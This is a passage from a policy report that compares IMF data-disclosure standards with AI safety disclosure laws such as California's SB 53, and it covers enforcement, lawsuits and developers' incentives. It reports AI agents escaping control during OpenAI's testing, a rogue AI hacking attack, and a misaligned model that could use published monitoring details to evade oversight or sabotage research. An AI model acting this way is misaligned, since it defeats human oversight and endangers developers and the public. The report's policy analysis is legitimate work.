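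New York amended its act in March 2026, bringing it closer to SB 53. California does not appear to have changed SB 53 since passing it. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

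Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Without audits, the state has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions to discover violations.

### Disclosure without a law

The OECD runs an international scheme that resembles the original GDDS. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire about how organisations apply the code. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took part in the first round. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) summarises that round.

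The questionnaire covers seven areas, including how an organisation identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents. The answers are mostly descriptions in the company's own words, and the OECD does not audit them. A reader can learn that a developer tests its models for biological risks, but not necessarily how any model scored. The GDDS had the same limitation.

Company frameworks began as voluntary documents too, and SB 53 now requires developers to follow them but sets no minimum standard for what they promise. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, with results ranging from 8% for Cohere's to 34% for Anthropic's. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear reason.

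SB 53 exposes a developer with a specific framework to more legal risk than one with a vague framework, because a promise to run a particular test before every launch is much easier to break than a promise to test "as appropriate." A developer can also rewrite its framework. It must publish any material change with a justification, but it has 30 days to do so and may publish after the launch that the change allowed.

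Even without a disclosure law, the US government has stopped a developer from offering its models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

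This is a far stronger sanction than anything in the IMF data standards, but it has none of their openness. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). SDDS subscribers can look up what they must publish and what happens if they don't, while American developers have no comparable public rules and the public does not get the test results.

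### Proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much the regulator would rely on developers' own reports.

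- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable if their models harmed third parties by acting in unintended ways. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

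Requiring approval before release would make disclosure much easier to enforce. Under SB 53, the state has to discover that a report is inadequate and then take the developer to court. A regulator with approval power could withhold permission until it received the missing results. This pressure would be weakest for internal deployment, since developers could still use unreleased models themselves. Evaluators inside the company would be better able to observe that use.

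### Which breaches a regulator can prove

Some disclosure duties are much harder to enforce than others. Under SB 53, the main kinds of breach differ in how hard they are to prove.

| Breach | What the state must show | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No report | The model is available and the report is not | Clear breach |
| Late report | The due date and the publication date | Clear at release; the public cannot check summaries of internal risks |
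| Missing field | The developer had a duty to include it | Often arguable, because the developer's own framework decides what it assesses |
| False result | The statement was misleading and important, and the developer cannot show reasonable good faith | Hard without internal records or a witness |
| Result never measured | The developer had a duty to run the test | Usually no breach, because the law names no tests |

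The February complaint against OpenAI shows how a missing item can lead to a dispute about wording. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for hacking, and the Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. If the state had written the rule, it could at least have clarified it for every developer at once.

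Rules against reporting false results are even harder to enforce. To win a case over a statement like Anthropic's "not yet a factor of two", the state would have to convince a court that leaving out the higher private estimate misled readers about catastrophic risk. The company could respond that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

Companies have no elections like those that led Greece and Argentina to correct their figures, so a regulator needs help from people inside them. SB 53 protects employees who report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law's main protections cover only staff whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who saw someone alter a test score might not be covered, though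 California's general whistleblower law could still apply.

A table like the IMF's could make the requirement in the last row easier to enforce. If the law required a score on a particular hacking test, a developer that never ran the test would have an empty field in its report. The regulator would no longer have to prove that the developer should have thought to run it. The EU's general duty to evaluate models is a step in this direction, but developers can still argue about which tests count as state of the art.

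Penalties also have to reflect how difficult a breach is to prove. A company that compares only money will comply if

fine > gain from the breach / probability of proof

Suppose skipping a test lets a developer launch earlier and earn an extra $20 million, and the regulator has a 25% chance of proving the breach. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to deter the developer. California's maximum for a single violation would be too low even if the regulator were certain to prove the breach. The EU's limit would be high enough for a large developer. A regulator can almost certainly prove that a report is missing or late, so for these breaches a preset daily fine would work better than a court case, as long as it rose with the developer's revenue.

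### Free speech

American developers can argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts usually accept rules that require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about their products, but are more sceptical of rules that make a company express an opinion or condemn itself.

Two cases suggest which disclosures courts might allow governments to require. Between 2014 and 2015, a federal appeals court upheld most of a rule on minerals from war zones in central Africa, but not the part that made companies state that their products had not been found "conflict free". In 2024, another appeals court blocked California from making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism.

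xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to describe their training data, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, is too vague and would expose trade secrets. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) summarises the state's reply that the law requires only factual and commercial information and does not force companies to give up trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

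A rule requiring a developer to publish its model's success rate on 100 set tasks looks fairly safe under these cases, and much safer than one requiring it to call the model a catastrophic risk. SB 53 falls between the two because it requires summaries of the developer's own risk assessments, which involve judgement. A narrow table of numbers would therefore be easier to defend and to check. If a court did block public disclosure, a legislature could instead require confidential reports to a regulator, like those banks have long had to file.

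### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Disclosing trade secrets can also raise a constitutional issue. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered health and safety data that a pesticide company had submitted to the government. It held that the government might owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for revealing data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. An AI law should therefore specify in advance which fields will become public, as the IMF's tables do.

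The details can often be less sensitive than they first appear. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures, so that a company could report the percentage of its computing that goes to internal models without revealing how many chips it has. They also note that developers already publish some comparable information. For instance, Anthropic has disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from using Claude Mythos Preview.

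Publishing descriptions of safeguards creates a different risk, because an attacker could use them to get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model might do the same if it found a description of how the company monitors it. SB 53 exempts confidential filings from California's public records law and limits access to the summaries of internal risks to officials who need them. These risks justify withholding the details of safeguards, but they don't justify hiding that a test exists or when the developer ran it.

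### State and federal law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as several states converge on similar laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some of those laws may face challenges under the order.

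But an executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and none of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. California would also let a developer follow a federal rule on incidents instead of the state's own, if the state judged the federal rule at least as strict. Breaking the federal rule would then also violate California law, so the state could sue even if federal officials did not.

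### Developers abroad and open-weight models

A state can enforce disclosure rules against a foreign developer that has an office, customers or money within its borders. Otherwise it may struggle to collect a fine. The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but a company with no European business has little reason to comply.

Italy faced this problem in January 2025, when its data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop handling Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers.

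A regulator cannot recall copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them, but it can still require a report at release. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights triggers the same duty as selling access. The EU exempts some open-source models from parts of its documentation rules, but not the most capable ones.

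Open weights let any qualified laboratory check some of a developer's report by rerunning the tests on the same model, but they make responsibility harder to assign when someone else alters the model. A developer might report honestly that its safeguards worked, and a stranger might remove them a week later. Under European Commission guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of its original training computation becomes responsible for the modified version. Removing safeguards usually takes far less computation than that. Because someone is likely to remove them, the original developer's report should include results for a version without safeguards.

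### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and said he was also monitoring whether other AI companies obeyed California law. His *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a legal demand for information at the end of that month, and he sued on 16 November.

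The suit relies on two general laws that long predate California's rules for AI. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state stop a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state can therefore sue over the July attack even though its own officials had decided that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with its assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, the company removed safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. If a court agrees, developers could be liable for promises in voluntary safety documents even where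 no disclosure law applies.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

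The investigation has already produced a figure that the disclosure laws had not. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two totals may not have been counted the same way. The state also complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. Even a government with legal powers can struggle to get a complete list from a company that has never had to keep one in a standard form.

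Each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, the maximum total would be at least $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts can instead count the misleading messages a company sent or the people who received them. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models.

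Four non-profits are also trying to use the unfair competition law, and have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so the unfair competition law lets these groups bring a case that they could not bring under SB 53. They cannot collect civil penalties under it, and they must show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property, which may be difficult.

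Lawsuits can compel companies to produce documents and witnesses to testify under oath, which no IMF official can do to a finance ministry. But lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong, take years, and produce evidence about one company that nobody can compare with evidence about others. A settlement could require OpenAI to report regularly to the state, but it wouldn't bind OpenAI's competitors. Lawsuits are therefore better suited to punishing false reports than to replacing routine reporting.

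### Market access in place of a treaty

All these powers depend on a government being willing to use them. A developer's home government may prefer to protect it, especially if that government sees AI as a race with other countries. The IMF's treaty obliges nearly every country to supply data, but no comparable treaty exists for AI.

An international tier could start, like the SDDS, with governments that chose to join. Each government would require its developers to complete the same table, publish a calendar of due dates, and record which reports were missing. Members could then accept one another's reports, so a developer would file once instead of separately in California, New York and Brussels. Members could also warn each other when a model developed in one country attacked a company in another.

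Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend similar cooperation, including evaluations that other countries can compare and review, and joint ways to check that companies keep their safety commitments. They found that most of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and compliance. Many members would therefore need technical help first, as many GDDS participants did.

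The threat of losing customers might persuade countries outside the tier. The United States used such a threat to gain access to audits of Chinese companies. American law requires inspections of the firms that audit companies listed on US exchanges, but China had refused inspectors full access for more than a decade. In 2020 Congress passed a law banning trade in a company's shares if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and American inspectors reported full access that December. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed.

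The governments of several large markets could jointly adopt a similar rule for AI, barring developers from selling a model there if they filed no report or refused inspection. The rule would have to treat domestic and foreign developers alike, or other governments would see it as protectionism. It would work only on companies that valued access to those markets. The Chinese companies needed American investors, but a developer that gives away its weights and earns its money at home would lose much less by being barred.

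For such a developer, governments could instead bar cloud companies from hosting a frontier model that had no report. Most businesses would then have a reason to avoid the model, and its developer would have a reason to file. Someone with enough chips of their own could still download and run it.

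## What reporters gain and lose by disclosing

The IMF hoped its data standards would need little enforcement because governments would profit from following them. Lenders would charge less interest to governments they knew more about, which would give governments a reason to join and keep publishing. The IMF's Tenth Review opens with a 2002 remark by Stanley Fischer, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, that nothing would improve standards more than lower borrowing costs for the countries that met them.

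### Why silence can be expensive

Suppose three governments are risky enough to warrant interest rates 2, 4 and 6 percentage points above the United States', but lenders can't tell them apart and so charge all three the average, 4 points. The safest government can save 2 points by publishing its accounts, so it does. Lenders now know that the other two are riskier on average and charge them 5. The middle government can then save a point by publishing, so it does too. Lenders can then infer that the one government that hasn't published is the riskiest.

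Economists call this unravelling, and it can stop early if publishing is costly. If publishing costs each government the equivalent of 1.5 points, the safest still publishes because it saves 2. The middle one would save only 1, so it does not publish. Unravelling also requires lenders to know that a government has the figures and to trust what it publishes.

### The first studies of borrowing costs

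A government's spread is the extra interest it pays compared with a very safe borrower. Lenders measure it in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

Cady (2005), in *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?*, examined new government bonds issued in dollars, yen and euros by several emerging economies. Spreads fell by close to 20%, or about 55 basis points, after a country joined the SDDS. On a $1 billion bond, that would save about $5.5 million a year.

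A larger study by Cady and Pellechio (2006), *Sovereign Borrowing Cost and the IMF's Data Standards Initiatives*, covered 320 bonds from 26 countries. It controlled for growth, inflation, debt, budget balance and other factors. Joining the SDDS appeared to cut spreads by 20%, or some 50 basis points, and joining the GDDS by 8%, or some 20 basis points. If the GDDS result is right, lenders charged countries less merely for describing their data and planning to improve them.

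### What survived the re-examination

De Resende and Loyola (2016) reran this work in *On the Effect of IMF Data Standards Initiatives*, a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, and found two main problems with the 2006 study. First, governments don't issue bonds every quarter, and Cady and Pellechio had filled each empty quarter with the spread on the country's last bond, so a single bond could count several times. Second, the study used a simple time trend to represent changes in world markets. If lenders everywhere became less worried about risk just as many countries were joining the SDDS, the resulting fall in spreads would look like an effect of joining.

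The table converts their estimates into percentage changes in spreads. The first row differs slightly from the published averages of 20% and 8%. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Version of the test | After joining the SDDS | After joining the GDDS |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and method | −17% | −9% |
| Allowing for changes that affect all countries in a quarter | −5%* | −9%* |
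| Leaving out quarters without a new bond | −7%* | +75% |
| Updated data, same countries | −17% | −9% |
| Updated data, more countries | −1%* | −3%* |

The original finding held up in new data for the same countries. It also mostly passed placebo tests, in which de Resende and Loyola replaced the real joining dates with false ones. The effect generally appeared only at or after the real date, though the evidence was weaker for the SDDS than for the GDDS. But when they built a better model with data on 90 countries from 1991 to 2013, they found no sign that either scheme reduced borrowing costs.

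They also rejected two related claims by IMF researchers. The first was that exchange rates became 20% steadier in countries that adopted the reserves template. The original study had counted only part of the effect in its model, and the full effect was indistinguishable from zero. The second was that meeting the SDDS requirements raised foreign direct investment by about 60%. That estimate depended on faulty treatment of the data.

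Their most damaging result may be that joining either scheme made no clear difference to a separate measure of how opaque 30 countries were. If lenders didn't learn more, they had no obvious reason to charge less. The measure is rough, however, and de Resende and Loyola accept that the standards may have improved statistics in ways they did not test.

### Joining and reforming at the same time

Even a clear fall in spreads would not prove that the standards caused it. A new finance minister might join the SDDS, cut the deficit and stop printing money in the same year, and lenders might care only about the last two.

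Choi and Hashimoto (2017), in *The Effects of Data Transparency Policy Reforms on Emerging Market Sovereign Bond Spreads*, tried to address this objection. Using data on 52 emerging economies, they checked whether growth, inflation, debt and three other measures had been unusually good or bad before countries joined, and found no clear pattern. They then compared spreads on bonds already in circulation during the four quarters before and after joining, for up to 26 countries. Bonds trade every day, so they had no missing quarters to fill in. Spreads fell by about 75 basis points from an average of 550.

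The result held after excluding Nigeria, whose spreads had fallen from about 1,700 basis points to 800, and after excluding countries that had joined around the time of an IMF loan programme. It did not hold when the comparison covered only one quarter either side of joining. The paper describes its check on economic conditions as necessary but not sufficient. With so few countries, the check could easily miss a pattern, and its six economic measures cannot capture lenders' confidence in a new minister.

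Choi and Hashimoto also repeated the test using the date each SDDS country met all the requirements, often years after it joined, and found a smaller effect. Lenders may have lowered their rates in advance because they expected countries to comply, or they may have rewarded the promise without checking much whether countries kept it.

The Tenth Review includes new IMF staff estimates of how spreads changed over the four quarters after a country joined the SDDS or began publishing data under the e-GDDS. Spreads fell significantly in both cases, and countries with weaker governance gained most. The underlying research, Gonzalez-Garcia (2023), *Data transparency and sovereign financing conditions*, relies on Choi and Hashimoto's work to address the selection problem. Gonzalez-Garcia also led the team that wrote the review, so the IMF's estimates are hardly an independent check.

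Evidence on other kinds of disclosure is mixed too. Moretti (2012), in *Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads*, studied 18 emerging economies and found that publishing outside assessments of their standards lowered spreads by nearly 30 basis points between 1999 and 2007, while publishing the IMF's regular country reports made almost no difference. Aguilar Pérez (2025), in *Gatekeepers of the Market?*, studied 67 economies over two decades and found that short public statements about the IMF's regular reviews did lower spreads. A World Bank working paper, *Assessing the returns on investment in data openness and transparency*, also finds a saving, but it depends on a country's institutions and debts.

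Openness probably lowers borrowing costs modestly for some governments, but nobody has established by how much, or how much of the effect comes from joining an IMF scheme. Governments that don't sell bonds abroad can't benefit directly, and in 2022 only a little over 40% of e-GDDS countries took part in global bond markets.

### Readers who did not read

Lenders can reward a standard only if they pay attention to it. The political scientist Layna Mosley investigated whether they do in *Attempting global standards* (2003). Her *Private Governance for the Public Good?* (2005) later summarised her finding that investors had been slow to embrace the SDDS, which left it without credible enforcement, and that many governments had been slow to adopt it. It also cites a 2003 study by Schneider that found little or no effect on spreads after allowing for growth and debt.

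Many governments eventually signed up and complied. *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter, 2004) reports that 58% of the emerging economies in a widely used bond index had met the SDDS requirements by the end of 2003. In East Asia, eight of the ten largest economies had done so, while none had fully adopted international accounting rules.

Walter explains the difference by how much compliance costs, especially for private companies, and how hard it is for outsiders to check. The SDDS demands little of companies, and anyone can look up whether a country meets it. Complying with bank regulation is expensive and hard to verify, so he expects governments to adopt the rules formally but let banks ignore them.

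Official figures on bank capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, suggest that this happened. In early 2002, Indonesia's main banks reported average capital of 19.3% of their risk-weighted assets, compared with 12.4% in the United States. A year later, the rating agency Moody's gave Indonesian banks an E for financial strength, its lowest grade, and American banks a B. The two measures cover different things, but if the capital figures were sound, it is hard to explain why Indonesian banks were rated so much lower.

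Even the SDDS offered limited protection. Walter points out that Thailand began posting information under the standard in September 1996, ten months before its currency collapsed.

AI disclosure would involve both of Walter's situations. A developer can publish a model report on time with little effort, and anyone can see whether it has done so. But it takes a lot of work to make a model's safeguards withstand attack, and outsiders can barely check the result. A developer in a hurry would therefore have good reason to file a reassuring report and leave the safeguards weak.

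### Who could play the lender's part

Government bond prices react to bad news within hours, but no comparable price exists for the safety of an AI model. Nobody appears to have tested whether more open developers pay less for capital or insurance, as Cady did for governments.

The available scores don't suggest that developers face strong pressure to be open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The 2025 edition used different criteria and added new companies, so the fall does not reflect a change in behaviour alone. IBM scored 95 in that edition and xAI scored 14. A month later, xAI announced $20 billion in new investment. Its very low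 score evidently did not deter investors, though this is only one company.

#### Shareholders

Lenders to a government want to avoid a default, so they worry about much the same things as the IMF. Shareholders in an AI company share the profits if a risky model sells well, but if the model kills people, they can lose no more than the price of their shares. They therefore want to know about dangers that might cost the company money, which are only some of the dangers that matter to the public.

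Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Buyers can sue the company if the statement contains an important falsehood or omission, and they don't have to prove that it was deliberate.

In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This was a much plainer answer than the "not yet a factor of two" in its public risk report three months earlier.

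Fear of lawsuits may have made Anthropic more direct, but there are other explanations. Its models had improved since August, and METR had published its own assessment five days before the filing. The statement also implies that Anthropic's products are likely to get better quickly, which is good news for investors. Because warnings in a filing help protect a company from later claims, lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so readers struggle to tell which ones the company takes seriously.

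#### Insurers

A liability insurer pays when a model harms other people, so it has better reasons than a shareholder to ask about danger. It could charge less to a developer with good test results, or refuse to cover one that withholds its results.

So far, insurers have often avoided AI risks because they know too little about them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Some specialists do offer cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to audits against a standard it helped to create.

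Limits on insurance cover are a deeper problem. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year, but an insurer that will pay at most $300 million would expect to pay only $300,000 a year. The insurer therefore has little reason to investigate the worst disasters, which the laws in California and New York mainly address. A government could make developers buy much more cover, as the United States does with nuclear plants, but insurers would have to be willing to sell it.

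#### Business and government buyers

Business customers can require disclosure in their contracts. A bank that uses an AI agent will want to know how often the agent leaks customer data or acts without permission. The bank has much less reason to pay for evidence about biological weapons, because a stranger's attack using the same model would probably cost the bank nothing.

Governments have wider interests and large budgets. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from suppliers of large language models. The aim was to keep the models politically neutral, but agencies could request test results on hacking or sabotage in the same way. Their influence depends on having other suppliers to choose from. If only two or three companies sell a good enough model, an agency may accept a poor report.

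Mosley expects private firms to enforce rules more willingly if they helped write them, but also expects such rules to favour those firms. If insurers and large customers chose the fields in an AI disclosure table, they would probably ask for detailed figures on outages, data leaks and copyright claims, but little about whether a model had sabotaged its developer's research. A regulator could let them add fields but not remove any.

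### What candour costs

A developer that publishes worrying results can look more dangerous than one that publishes nothing. METR could criticise Anthropic's monitoring only because the company let it see the evidence. A rival that refused all outside reviews would avoid such criticism, even if its monitoring were worse. In the unravelling example, lenders punish silence because they assume the worst, but most chatbot users don't know which tests the developer ran, so they can't notice that one is missing.

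A country loses little if its neighbours learn its inflation rate, but a developer's results can help its rivals, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's findings. A fairly safe developer might stay silent, like the governments facing a cost of 1.5 points, because disclosure would hurt it more than help it.

Capability scores are unusual because an alarming result can also be good publicity. A high score for hacking is evidence to a regulator that criminals might misuse the model, and to a security company that the model would be good at finding flaws in its software. A finance minister could not advertise a large hidden debt in this way. Developers may therefore publish alarming capability scores freely, and even choose the tests that make a model look most powerful, while saying little about how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

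Requiring every developer to disclose removes much of the penalty for candour. If all of them must report how often attackers defeated their safeguards, an honest company no longer stands out for reporting a number. The requirement also gives a cautious company some protection from rivals who would otherwise gain by keeping quiet. But a company that falsifies its figure would still look safer than its honest competitors.

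### What developers would publish anyway

The table below shows how these incentives apply to the main kinds of AI data. The assessments are this report's own, and a company's incentives could change if, for example, it were about to sell shares.

| Data | Would developers publish it without a law? | What a law would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in coding, science and mathematics | Usually, because they attract customers | Common test conditions |
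| Scores for hacking and biology | Sometimes, because they show strength but invite restrictions | A duty to run and report set tests |
| Descriptions of safeguards | Usually, because they reassure buyers | Results of attempts to defeat them |
| Successful attacks on safeguards | Rarely | A duty to report, with details for the regulator only |
| Abilities and use of unreleased models | Rarely, except to impress investors | Fixed questions every quarter |
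| Division of computing power | Rarely | Shared definitions and access to logs |
| Incidents and near misses | Mainly when outsiders are likely to find out | Urgent reports, quarterly counts and zero returns |

A legislature with limited time should start with incidents and the rows marked "rarely". Market pressure already leads developers to publish plenty of ordinary capability scores, and a rule on test conditions would make these easier to compare. Rules on safeguards need the most careful drafting, because a developer can satisfy a vague duty with a reassuring description it would have given its customers anyway.
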